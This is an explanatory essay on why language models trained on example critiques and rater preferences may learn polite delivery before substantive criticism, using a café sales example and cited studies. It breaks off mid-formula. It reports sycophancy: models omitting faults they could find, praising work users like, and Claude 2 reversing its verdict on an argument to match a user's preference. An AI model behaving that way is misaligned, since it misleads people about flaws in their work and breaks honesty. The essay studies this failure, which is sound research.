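# How language models can learn the tone of human criticism without its content

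## What a critique contains and how models learn to write one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time, following patterns in its training text. People now ask these models to criticise almost anything they have written, from school essays and short stories to business plans and scientific papers. The replies are usually courteous and well organised, but they can still leave out the main thing wrong with the work, and an author who has not noticed the fault cannot easily tell that the reply has missed it.

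A critique can be split into content and delivery. The content is the faults it names, the evidence for them and the advice on what to do about them. The delivery is everything else, including warmth, praise, hedging, length and layout. Nelson and Schunn (2009) made a similar division in *The nature of feedback*, which coded 1,073 segments of comments from an online peer-review system for student writing. They put some features under cognition (summarising the paper, identifying a problem, locating it, explaining it, offering a solution) and others under affect (praise, and the softening of criticism with compliments, questions or hedges). In one of their examples of softening, the reviewer says the main points are very clear and then asks for examples. Removing the compliment would not change the request. Nelson and Schunn count a summary of the paper as cognitive, but a summary that names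 no fault adds nothing to a critique's content, even if it makes the critic look attentive.

Marking schemes for machine feedback also often score tone separately from content. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for feedback on short answers in introductory programming courses. Markers check separately whether the feedback identifies a flaw, gives the student usable guidance, has a suitable tone, acknowledges what the student got right and avoids giving the answer away. The paper also describes an earlier scheme for school essays, by Steiss and colleagues, with one score for concentrating on essential features and another for a supportive tone. With separate scores, a kind tone can't make up for failing to identify a fault. However, the programming scheme requires feedback to identify only one flaw, which may be enough for an answer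 of a sentence or two. In a longer piece of work, a critic could meet that requirement by pointing out a spelling mistake and missing a serious flaw in the argument.

Three narrower questions deal with this better. They come from *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark et al., 2025), a study in which people rated machine feedback on short stories. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) named them priority, specificity and actionability. Feedback has priority if it addresses the most serious fault in the work. It is specific if it applies only to this work. It is actionable if following it would improve the work; giving the author something to do is not enough.

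Feedback can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Five readers with experience of writing or editing rated 600 pieces of story feedback for Stahl and colleagues. No two criteria had a correlation above 0.31, where 1 would mean that the feedback ranked in the same order on both. None of the three directly measures whether the criticism is true, as Stahl and colleagues acknowledge. Actionability comes closest, because acting on a false criticism seldom improves anything.

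### A worked example

Suppose a café owner introduces a loyalty card in December and claims in a short note that the card raised sales by 20%. The evidence is that the café sold 20% more in December than in November. The owner asks for feedback and gets three replies.

Feedback A: "Thank you for sharing this! Your enthusiasm for the loyalty card really comes through, and opening with a concrete figure is a great choice. To make the piece even stronger, you could say a little more about your customers, consider whether other factors may have played a role, and finish with a clear takeaway. Overall, this is a promising account of a creative idea."

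Feedback B: "December sales rise every year, so compare with last December."

Feedback C: "A 20% rise is good news, and it's natural to credit the card, since it arrived the same month. But sales rise every December, so it would be better to compare this December with last December than with November."

B meets all three criteria. It identifies the flaw in the one comparison that supports the note's only claim. The remark would make no sense about a card that started in March. The owner can also act on it by checking last year's books. Suppose the café took £10,000 in November and £12,000 in December, but had taken £11,900 the December before. The rise over the year is then less than 1%, and the season accounts for nearly all of the 20% rise since November. Last December is not a perfect baseline, since prices may have gone up or a rival may have closed in the meantime, but using it would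 still make the note much better, which is all actionability requires.

C earns the same marks as B because it has the same content. The two differ only in delivery, which may matter a good deal to whether the owner takes the advice but doesn't affect whether the critique contains it.

A mentions the loyalty card and the figure, but it isn't specific to this note, because anyone could replace "loyalty card" with "new menu" and send it to another café. The owner could also follow every suggestion in it, adding a paragraph about the regulars and a rousing last line, and the claim that the card raised sales by 20% would still be in the note. The phrase "other factors" makes A harder to mark, because the season is one of those factors and a generous marker might give A some credit for hinting at it. But only a reader who already suspects the season can take the hint. For anyone else, A leaves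 the author to find the fault, so it fails on priority, and the rest of its advice does little for the other two criteria.

A and C are about equally warm, so tone is a poor guide to which of them the owner has received. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. In their example, a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge poor, and asks whether the model likes it. The model can keep its judgement and reply either that it understands the appeal but sees important flaws, or that the poem is bad and the user is wrong to like it. It can also give up its judgement and agree with the user, either at friendly length or in one flat sentence. Isley and colleagues use the term receptiveness, from social psychology, for wording that shows the speaker has heard and considered another person's view, whether or not the speaker agrees. Its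 usual signs include acknowledgement, hedging, an emphasis on common ground and positive phrasing, and several of these appear in both A and C.

### Fault not found, and fault found but not said

Two failures can produce feedback A. In one, the model does not find the fault. However anyone asks, it never raises the objection about the season, and it offers pleasant generalities instead. In the other, the model could find the fault but does not mention it. It would object to the comparison with November if the note were presented as a stranger's work, but it leaves the objection out when replying to a proud owner. The wording of A can be identical in both cases, so studying it more closely does not show which failure occurred.

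These two failures need very different remedies. If the model doesn't find the fault, its developers need a more capable critic, or one that works on the problem for longer before answering. Making the model blunter would only produce a rude version of A. If the model finds the fault but leaves it out, it is already a capable critic, and the developers need to learn what in its training or in the owner's request keeps the objection out of the reply.

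The second failure is a form of what researchers call sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or giving way to a user when the case does not warrant it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sort replies to users' claims into seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. Omission is its own type, one step from neutral towards agreement, and Feedback A would fit it quite well. But classifying a reply as omission does not establish that the model had the missing objection available, because a model that cannot identify the problem with November will omit it too.

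To tell the failures apart, one has to ask the same model about the same work under other conditions, most obviously with the owner left out. Isley and colleagues do this with forum posts in which people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They give a model the poster's own account, then a neutral third-person account of the same quarrel, and compare how much the model blames the poster each time. Comparing a model's answers with each other is useful where reasonable people disagree about the right answer. For the café, the neutral version might present the note as an anonymous text and ask for an assessment. If the model raises the objection about the season there but not in its reply to the owner, it could find the fault and did not say it. If it raises the objection in neither, it probably did not find the fault. The neutral version must not give more help than the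 original, though. Asking "Did the card really cause the rise?" would remove the owner's pride as a factor, but it would also strongly hint at the fault.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) apply the same logic in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. Before running their experiments, they keep only the questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested an answer. If a user then claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, the reason can't be that the model doesn't know how to subtract. They also record praise separately from agreement, because a model can praise the user and still give the right answer.

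The other test is to ask the model only for the worst fault in the work. This leaves no room for praise or minor suggestions, which removes most of the reason for leaving the objection out. A correct answer is good evidence that the model could find the fault, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that it couldn't. When Rashkin and colleagues told models to spot the one problem in a story and describe it in a sentence, raters gave the replies an average of 0.44 out of 1 for addressing the biggest problem. The average was 0.72 when the models wrote a bulleted list with a set of possible faults to consider. Those models were of the GPT-4 generation and earlier, and a list has more chances of including the right item, but the gap is large enough to make a single miss hard to interpret. It makes sense to run both tests more than once, because a model's answers vary between attempts.

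Asking for the worst fault also presupposes that there is one, so a model may report a fault in sound work. Chen and colleagues recount a study by Estévez-Ayres and colleagues in which two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, had to detect three kinds of timing error in 52 student programs. The models often caught nearly all the real errors, but at best 44% of the errors they reported were real. A tester could give the model a corrected version of the café note, one that already compares this December with last December, and see whether it still reports a seasonal problem. If it does, its success with the original note is little evidence that it read the argument.

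*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says they should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". It counts deliberately vague answers, given to placate someone, as a breach of honesty. C follows this rule. A breaks it only if the model had the objection and left it out. If the model never found the fault, A reflects a lack of ability, which a rule about honesty doesn't cover.

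### How developers train a model to answer

Developers train a model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text across an enormous body of writing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage is meant to give the model a broad base of information and an understanding of context. The text will include warnings about seasonal sales figures and a vast number of polite comments on other people's drafts. The resulting base model has absorbed this information but can do "almost nothing with it on command", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages. Given the café owner's note, a base model might continue it with a paragraph about the cakes.

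The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on requests paired with good answers, and it learns to reproduce those answers word by word. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a ChatGPT update it had to withdraw, describes the examples as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. One pair might be the café note and feedback C. After this stage, the model responds to a request for criticism with something in the form of a critique.

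Developers then collect preferences. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that people no longer have to write an ideal answer at this point. They compare several answers from the model and choose between them. A rater might see A and C side by side and pick C. The records of these choices are called preference data. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), points out that a choice between two answers may not show how strong the preference was. It can also leave out the reason, since the entry is the same whether a rater picks C for the point about last December or because it is shorter.

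Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score that stands in for a rater's judgement. It learns from thousands of comparisons and, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes, does not need to write anything. It is useful because it can score answers no rater has seen, and more of them than any team of raters could.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers to many requests. The reward model scores them, the training procedure adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If the reward model gives A a higher score than C, the policy will learn to write more replies like A, whether or not a careful rater would have agreed with that ranking.

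In practice, developers go back and collect new preferences, revise the reward model and train again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a continuing process. A popular shortcut called direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. Another language model may make the comparisons in place of a person. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct and whether users like it, and the weight of each affects how the finished model behaves. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, developers often leave out preferences and reward the policy for being right. A computer could check a critique of the café note in that way only if someone first wrote down what is wrong with the note.

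## Why training on example critiques can teach tone before content

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to criticize by copying example critiques. Someone writing to an author has usually decided which faults to mention, and how gently, before writing the critique. The model therefore learns to reproduce the results of those decisions.

### How people soften criticism

The best-known account of this behaviour is politeness theory, by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. It starts from "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to be free of impositions. eLanguages' *social interaction and face*, a teaching exercise on the theory, gives the example of asking to borrow a pen, which threatens the other person's negative face. Criticism, disagreement and complaints threaten positive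 face. Advice on what to change also imposes a little on the author's time, so a useful critique can threaten both.

According to teaching notes from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, a critic first decides whether to make the criticism at all. A critic who goes ahead can be blunt, add something that protects the listener's face, or drop a hint. The three replies to the café owner fit this scheme well: B is blunt, C protects the owner's face, and "other factors" in A is at most a hint. A critic who chooses a hint or silence out of politeness changes the content of the critique as well as its delivery.

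Scholars disagree about how well politeness theory applies across languages. In *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, Dimitrova-Galaczi attributes the lack of an agreed definition of politeness to a constant tension between its universal and language-specific aspects. Example critiques from one country's universities will probably reflect that country's ideas about how blunt a critic may be.

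People often keep quiet about bad news, which Rosen and Tesser named the mum effect in 1970 after an experiment. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the experiment. While each participant was working on a task, an experimenter came in and said that someone who was not in the room should phone home for good news or bad news. That person, who was secretly working with the experimenters, arrived soon afterwards. Of the 36 participants, 35 mentioned the message. When the news was good, 82% of them said so, but when it was bad, only 26% did, even after the new arrival asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

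In 1972 Tesser, Rosen and Conlee tested whether people dislike mentioning bad news in general or only dislike telling the person it concerns. Either that person or an uninvolved third party came back into the room. When it was the third party, 85% of participants explained that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. When it was the person concerned, everyone with good news shared it, but only half of those with bad news did. All the participants had the information, so withholding it resembles a model finding a fault and not mentioning it. The design also resembles the test in which a model assesses the café note with the owner left out.

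*It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) used a situation closer to feedback on work. Students imagined that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score, which decided whether the friend would graduate on time, and that the friend then asked about it. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Among the possible motives Dibble compared, fear of distressing the friend had a weight of 0.79 in predicting reluctance, and fear of being blamed had a weight of 0.12. Dibble leaves open whether people would behave the same way with a real friend.

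Unlike a messenger, a critic has formed the judgement being delivered, and it may be wrong. A person's role also matters. When Head and colleagues had students play managers who had to pass on budget decisions, the students delivered refusals face to face more often than by telephone or memo. Head and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Fisher, which found that superiors gave feedback faster when a subordinate had performed badly, although the subordinate's performance also affected how much the superiors distorted their ratings. So people whose job is to criticise often do it, and their softening is more likely to be in the wording.

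Teachers usually soften their criticism. Hyland and Hyland (2001), in *Sugaring the pill*, analysed the written feedback that two teachers gave to learners of English over a whole course. Praise was the most frequent element, but the teachers often used it to soften a criticism or suggestion rather than simply to respond to good work. They also hedged, turned criticisms into questions and presented them as personal opinions. Lazar and Ryder, in *Speaking the same language*, list some of the wording, such as "a little", "it seems", "I wonder" and "might".

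*A Systemic Functional Linguistics Discourse Analysis of Learner-Centered, Generative AI Feedback*, by Zapata, Tzirides and colleagues, cites other studies that found similar habits in human feedback. Lee found that the most common hedges in 126 feedback reports from British universities were "could", "might" and "would", and that markers used them mostly in criticism and suggestions. Pearson, reviewing about 30 years of research, describes putting praise and criticism in the same sentence as a hallmark of effective feedback.

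But students can misread softened criticism. Hyland and Hyland found that some students did not understand comments because they were too indirect, and Lazar and Ryder add that students were often unsure whether they needed to act on such comments. A teacher who writes "you might want to look at last December" may think that the comparison with November ruins the argument. A student can easily read the comment as an optional suggestion and not learn of the fault it points to.

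Teachers sometimes write "might" because they are unsure and sometimes only to be polite, and the word looks the same in both cases. If they hedge nearly every criticism, a model trained on their comments can predict those comments quite well by putting a hedge before every criticism, but it will have little evidence of when a teacher was actually unsure.

Comments also follow a regular order. Zapata and colleagues describe a study by Mirador, who found six typical moves in instructors' comments on graduate students' writing: a general impression, a recapitulation of the student's ideas, strengths, weaknesses, suggestions and an overall judgement. Feedback A follows most of this sequence, with thanks to the owner, praise for the enthusiasm and the opening figure, some suggestions and a closing verdict. It skips the weaknesses, and the words "even stronger" make the omission harder to notice.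 A model could learn this sequence from comments on any subject, because it hardly depends on the work being reviewed.

Plenty of human criticism is harsh. In the 1980s Bob Connors and a colleague collected a large random sample of first-year student writing. Most of the teachers' comments were negative and some were mean-spirited, according to a post on Macmillan's community site. A model could copy that tone as easily as a gentle one. Courtesy is useful too, since many of the students Treglia (2008) studied felt discouraged by instructions that conveyed no trust in their ability to revise. The tone a model learns therefore depends a good deal on whose comments its developers collect.

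### What the finished comment leaves out

Before writing feedback C, the critic noticed that "raised" is a claim about cause, asked what else changes between November and December, and remembered that the café is busier at that time every year. None of these steps appear in the two sentences the owner received.

A model that trains on C has only the café note and those two sentences. It can learn that a remark about the season goes with a note about December sales, which is right here but would be wrong for a café that had already compared this December with last December. The example doesn't show the step of checking for that comparison, so the model has to infer it from many finished comments. It may well do so if the examples are numerous and varied, because performing the check would help it predict the comments, but the check is much harder to learn than the phrase "good news".

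A worse problem arises when reviewers hold back criticism. Suppose a reviewer spots the seasonal fault, decides mentioning it would hurt the owner's feelings, and writes A. If developers collect A as an ideal response, training makes the model more likely to give A in reply to the flawed note and less likely to name the fault. The developers cannot tell from the record that the reviewer saw the fault. Collecting more examples from equally tactful reviewers would only strengthen this tendency.

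### How the training loss counts words

The training procedure measures how far the model is from reproducing the examples with a number called the loss. Let x be the request, including the café note, and let y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ be the tokens of the example reply, where a token is a word or part of a word. The loss on this example is

L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

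Each p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the example, given the request and the example's earlier tokens. A token that the model predicts with certainty adds nothing to the loss, and the less probable a token is, the more it adds. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token that adds 2.0 nats had a probability of about one in seven, and one that adds 4.0 nats had a probability of about one in 55. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss over all the examples.

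The loss formula has no separate term for content. Suppose, in an invented example, that a critique has 100 tokens, of which 80 are delivery and 20 are content. Before fine-tuning, the loss is 2.0 nats per delivery token and 4.0 per content token, because polite phrases are easier to guess than a particular fault. The total is 160 + 80 = 240 nats. Fine-tuning then teaches the model the phrasing that the examples share, and the loss per delivery token drops to 0.8 nats. The total is now 64 + 80 = 144 nats, which is 40% lower, but the model is no better at predicting which fault the critic will name.

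The opposite case is a model that predicts every content token with certainty but has learned none of the shared phrasing.

| Model | Delivery (80 tokens) | Content (20 tokens) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Has learned only the phrasing | 64 | 80 | 144 |
| Has learned only the content | 160 | 0 | 160 |

A developer who compared the two models only by loss would wrongly choose the one that has learned only the phrasing, because its loss is lower, even though the other model can identify exactly what the human critic would object to.

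The strength of this effect depends on the examples. Feedback B is nearly all content, so a model trained only on examples like B would have little tone to learn. Dividing tokens into tone and content also oversimplifies real language, since the "but" in C helps with both.

Phrasing is also easier to learn because it repeats. "To make this even stronger" might occur in thousands of examples, each pushing the model in the same direction, while the point about last December might occur once. That point and a good objection to another essay may share no wording, even though both rely on a general skill such as checking whether a comparison is fair.

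Once the model has learned the phrasing, content accounts for 80 of the remaining 144 nats of loss, or 56%, up from a third at the start. Further training can therefore reduce the loss more by improving content than by improving tone. Some of that reduction can come from memorising particular critiques, which doesn't help with a new note, so developers also measure the loss on examples kept out of training.

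The loss on content tokens can fall, even on new examples, without the model getting better at finding faults. The model predicts each token from the human critic's own earlier words. After "But sales rise every", the word "December" is easy to predict. Deciding to bring up the season is harder, but that decision affects only a token or two near the beginning of the sentence. When the finished model replies to a real café owner, it has no human sentence to continue and must make that decision itself.

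The effect of fine-tuning on critiques depends largely on what the model could already do. A base model trained on a lot of text about retail may already be able to produce the seasonal objection, and may only need to learn that a request for criticism calls for such an objection. Learning the form of a critique could then bring out content the model already had. If the model can't find the fault, the same training may teach it only the form.

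### Copying ChatGPT's answers

An early experiment on general question answering shows the difference. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined fine-tuning a small open model on ChatGPT's answers, which was then a popular way to build a cheap chatbot. Several groups had announced that their copies were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande and colleagues made their own from models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had put online. They computed the loss only on ChatGPT's answers, not the users' questions.

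About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new requests, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Gudibande and colleagues had removed programming requests because crowd workers could not reliably review the answers. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings followed the same trends as the workers' ratings.

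Broad imitation of ChatGPT did not, however, improve scores on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after it trained on ChatGPT's conversations, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on the tests of general knowledge and programming did not improve either, and adding more of the same data did not help.

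The style of the answers, meanwhile, had moved most of the way to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, and the copy with the most training did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself used a list again in 83% of its second answers to the same requests, so the copy had hardly anything left to learn about when to use one. Tone changed even sooner, with GPT-4 judging 57% of the original model's answers to be authoritative and 99% after only 20 million tokens of training.

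In one example, somebody asks how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the copy both give an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the copy's is completely wrong, but a reader who doesn't know the subject would have trouble choosing between them.

But imitation did teach content when the examples were narrow enough. Gudibande and colleagues also trained the 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark. Its score on that benchmark rose from 20 to 27, which closed more than half of the gap to ChatGPT. By analogy, several thousand critiques of sales reports might teach a model more about critiquing sales reports than the same number of critiques on mixed subjects. Starting from a larger base model also improved the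 ratings and the test scores. Gudibande and colleagues think that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly helps it use them.

Those who hold this view, along with several other researchers, warn that a model trained on statements beyond its knowledge may learn to guess. Example critiques can easily contain such statements. A reviewer who has seen the café's accounts might write that it took £11,900 last December, a figure that is not in the note. A model that learns to reproduce that sentence is learning to produce precise figures without a source, and an invented figure in a critique looks like evidence.

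### Copying the working as well as the answer

The models in that study are now several generations old, and the answers they copied mostly gave conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Developers have since changed what smaller models copy. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had its large R1 model write out long chains of reasoning, including intermediate steps and checks, before the final answer. It then fine-tuned smaller models on this output, a method called distillation.

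The results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that imitation teaches only style. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the distilled models, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, solved 49.2% of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) problems on a first attempt. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family without this training, solved 14.4%. Every AIME answer is a number, so a confident tone doesn't raise the score. The two models differ in other ways, however, so distillation may not account for the whole gap.

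For critiques, the equivalent would be examples that include the critic's reading and checking. An example for the café note might identify the claim, list what changed between November and December, and look for a fairer comparison before giving the reply. Human critics seldom write these steps down. Researchers can get some of them by asking critics to think aloud while they mark, as Hyland and Hyland did to explore why teachers softened their comments, but that is slow. A developer who wants thousands of examples will probably use another model to write them.

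### Fine-tuning critics on machine-written critiques

Tang and colleagues did this for mathematics. They had a stronger model, a 32-billion-parameter relative of the distilled model above, criticise attempted solutions to problems. Each critique contained reasoning, a verdict on whether the solution was correct and suggestions for revising it. They discarded critiques that gave the wrong verdict, broke the instructions or risked giving away the answer, and used the remaining 10,000 or so to fine-tune the two 14-billion-parameter models as critics. Since a machine wrote all the critiques and the subject was mathematics, the experiment tests imitation and doesn't involve human courtesy.

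The critics then judged solutions to the 2025 AIME problems. If a critic rejected a solution, the model that had written it used the critique to try again. Tang and colleagues recorded how often the verdicts and the final solutions were correct. For comparison, they had each model criticise its own solutions without extra training.

| Model solving the problems | Critic | Correct verdicts | Correct final solutions |
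|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | – | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | itself | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | fine-tuned | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | none | – | 49.2% |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | itself | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | fine-tuned | 78.9% | 51.4% |

With Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the verdicts by almost 29 percentage points, but the critic produced only six more correct final solutions per thousand than no critique.

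Tang and colleagues looked at the critiques to see why. The critics often reached a correct verdict through shallow or mistaken reasoning. They typically pointed to the error in the solution but then offered vague suggestions or restated the problem's requirements. A comparable comment on the café note would be: "There is a problem with the comparison to November. Make sure that your evidence supports your claim." This comment identifies a specific, high-priority problem, but an owner who didn't already understand the problem would not know how to fix it.

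The way Tang and colleagues selected the examples probably explains part of this. They checked that every verdict was correct, but not whether the reasoning behind it was sound or whether anybody could use the suggestions to fix a solution. The fine-tuned critics improved most at giving correct verdicts, which the selection had guaranteed in the examples. The instructions may also have contributed, because they asked for comments that would help a student see the error without revealing the answer, and a critic can satisfy that request by being vague.

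The Qwen2.5 critic also trained only on the text that followed the long reasoning, and its critiques stayed below 500 tokens on average. This makes it the closer parallel to a model that learns from finished comments. The distilled critic's examples included the reasoning, but its advice was not clearly more useful than the same model's criticism of its own work. (Tang and colleagues report the self-criticism result as 52.1% in one place and 50.0% in another, so it is unclear which did better.) That model had already learned to reason at length before the experiment, so the examples may have had less to add.

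Fine-tuning did teach the critics to give correct verdicts, which are content, though only a little. It is harder to tell how much they learned, because Tang and colleagues do not report what share of the test solutions were wrong. If that share matched Qwen2.5-14B's usual failure rate, a critic that rejected everything would have been right about 86% of the time, so some of the rise to 80.6% could come from rejecting more solutions. This is less of a concern for the distilled model, which solves about half of the problems, but its verdicts improved by only about seven points.

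Another of their tests avoids this problem, because a critic that rejected everything would be no use in it. Qwen2.5-14B attempts each question 64 times, the critic throws out the solutions it judges wrong, and the most common remaining answer becomes the final one. On the 2024 AIME, the fine-tuned critic raised accuracy from 16.6% to 23.9%, compared with 21.2% when Qwen judged its own solutions. So the critic's verdicts did carry information, though they helped less on the 2025 exam, where accuracy rose only from 23.3% to 23.4%.

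Better advice could have helped Qwen2.5-14B. The model improved by several points when it revised its solutions with the help of critics that Tang and colleagues later trained by reinforcement learning, so it was not too weak to use any criticism.

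## What raters reward when they compare answers

After training on example critiques, a model learns from raters' choices between its replies. It can learn to criticise well from those choices only if the raters recognise good criticism and prefer it.

Suppose a rater compares feedback A and feedback C on the café note. C mentions last December, which makes the fault obvious, so the rater will probably prefer C. If both replies instead resemble A and differ only in their compliments, neither mentions the season, and the rater will notice the omission only by finding the fault unaided. To judge priority, a rater must first find the most serious fault in the work, as a critic would, whereas anyone can see at a glance which reply is longer or friendlier.

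In an invented example, a model produces 100 pairs of critiques, and in 70 of them neither critique names the main fault. Delivery and minor points decide those 70 choices, because even careful raters can't reward an objection that neither critique contains. In the other 30 pairs, one critique names the fault, and raters pick it 80% of the time. The preference data then contains 24 choices in favour of naming the main fault, 6 against, and 70 that give no information either way.

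### Judging by what is visible

Psychologists describe this kind of inference with the lens model, in which a judge uses visible cues to estimate a quality that can't be observed directly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies the lens model to PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first rated how much they cared about various attributes of AI answers and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. On average, they rated the importance of helpfulness at 89.6 out of 100 and the importance of being factual at 88.7.

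The scores were at least as closely associated with features the survey had not asked about, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, as with text measures designed to represent the surveyed attributes. People who cared more about an attribute favoured answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not answers that did better on the text measure for it. This suggests that a rater who wants accuracy rewards the impression of accuracy, which depends partly on delivery. The text measures are crude, however, so the results do not prove that people are indifferent to facts.

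Confidence is one cue that raters reward. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that overall preference scores reflect many kinds of error but underrepresent factual mistakes and inconsistency. When the researchers varied how assertive the answers were, people preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness also distorted their judgement of which answers contained errors. Raters might therefore prefer a critic who flatly tells the café owner that the prices are too high over one who correctly says that the season "may" explain the rise.

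Raters do better when they know the subject or can follow the explanation. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers two replies to a user who held one of 266 common misconceptions. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. The workers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The test was tough because the researchers had selected each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts. The workers did not hold the misconception themselves, so wounded pride can't explain their mistakes.

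### When the rater wrote the work

An author has some advantages over a third party in judging criticism. The café owner knows whether the café ran a promotion last December, and can tell when a critic has misread the note. But the owner also has more to lose from criticism, and has already looked at the comparison with November without seeing a problem.

For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues asked authors, reviewers and the senior reviewers who oversee them to rate the reviews that papers had received at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. Authors scored reviews recommending rejection of their own paper 1.4 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than reviews recommending acceptance. The analysis controlled for the reviews' length and their quality as rated by other people. Authors also gave the rejecting reviews lower scores on every criterion,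 including whether they were constructive. Someone who wants help with a draft may take criticism better than these authors did, because a rejection can damage a career.

Third parties were also biased judges of content. Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 but added no new criticism. They randomly assigned 458 reviewers and senior reviewers, none of whom had handled the papers, to rate a short or a long version. Although the long versions covered nothing more, they scored 0.56 points higher overall and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for covering everything a review should.

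Unlike most paid raters, these raters were experts who had the paper in front of them. Their ratings still contain some information about content. Goldberg and colleagues describe an older experiment in which researchers wrote a fake manuscript with known flaws, collected reviews of it and asked editors to rate the reviews. The editors' ratings rose somewhat with the number of flaws a reviewer reported.

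### Feedback that follows the user's opinion

If raters like to hear their own opinion, models trained on their choices might adjust their feedback to match it. Sharma and colleagues tested this in 2023 with five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked for comments on solutions to mathematics problems, on poems, and on arguments, most of which contained a deliberate logical error. Sometimes they added that the user really liked the text, really disliked it, had written it or hadn't. GPT-4 then judged whether these comments were more positive than the ones the assistant gave on the same text when nothing was added.

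Feedback was usually more positive when the user said they liked or had written the text, and it became more negative when they said they disliked it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer model, and found the same pattern. They ran it once with the model's default behaviour and once with instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the user's statement made the feedback more positive. If the statement had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

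| User's statement about the text | Default | Told to be objective |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

Liking the text had a larger effect than having written it, so the model responds to more than pride of authorship. The instructions reduced the effect of praise considerably but didn't remove it.

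Feedback can become more positive without getting worse. A model could make the same objections more kindly, as C does, and this test would count the change. In at least one case, the judgement changed as well. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 2 an argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight is a mixture of all visible colours. When the user disliked the argument, Claude 2 replied that it rested on a flawed premise and that sunlight was not a true mix, but when the user liked it, Claude 2 called the same premise accurate and the reasoning sound. This is substantive deference, a change in the model's judgement because of what the user seems to want.

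### What the choices of raters had in common

To find out whether ratings could have taught models to do this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 choices from HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which crowd workers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature counted:

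P(A is preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

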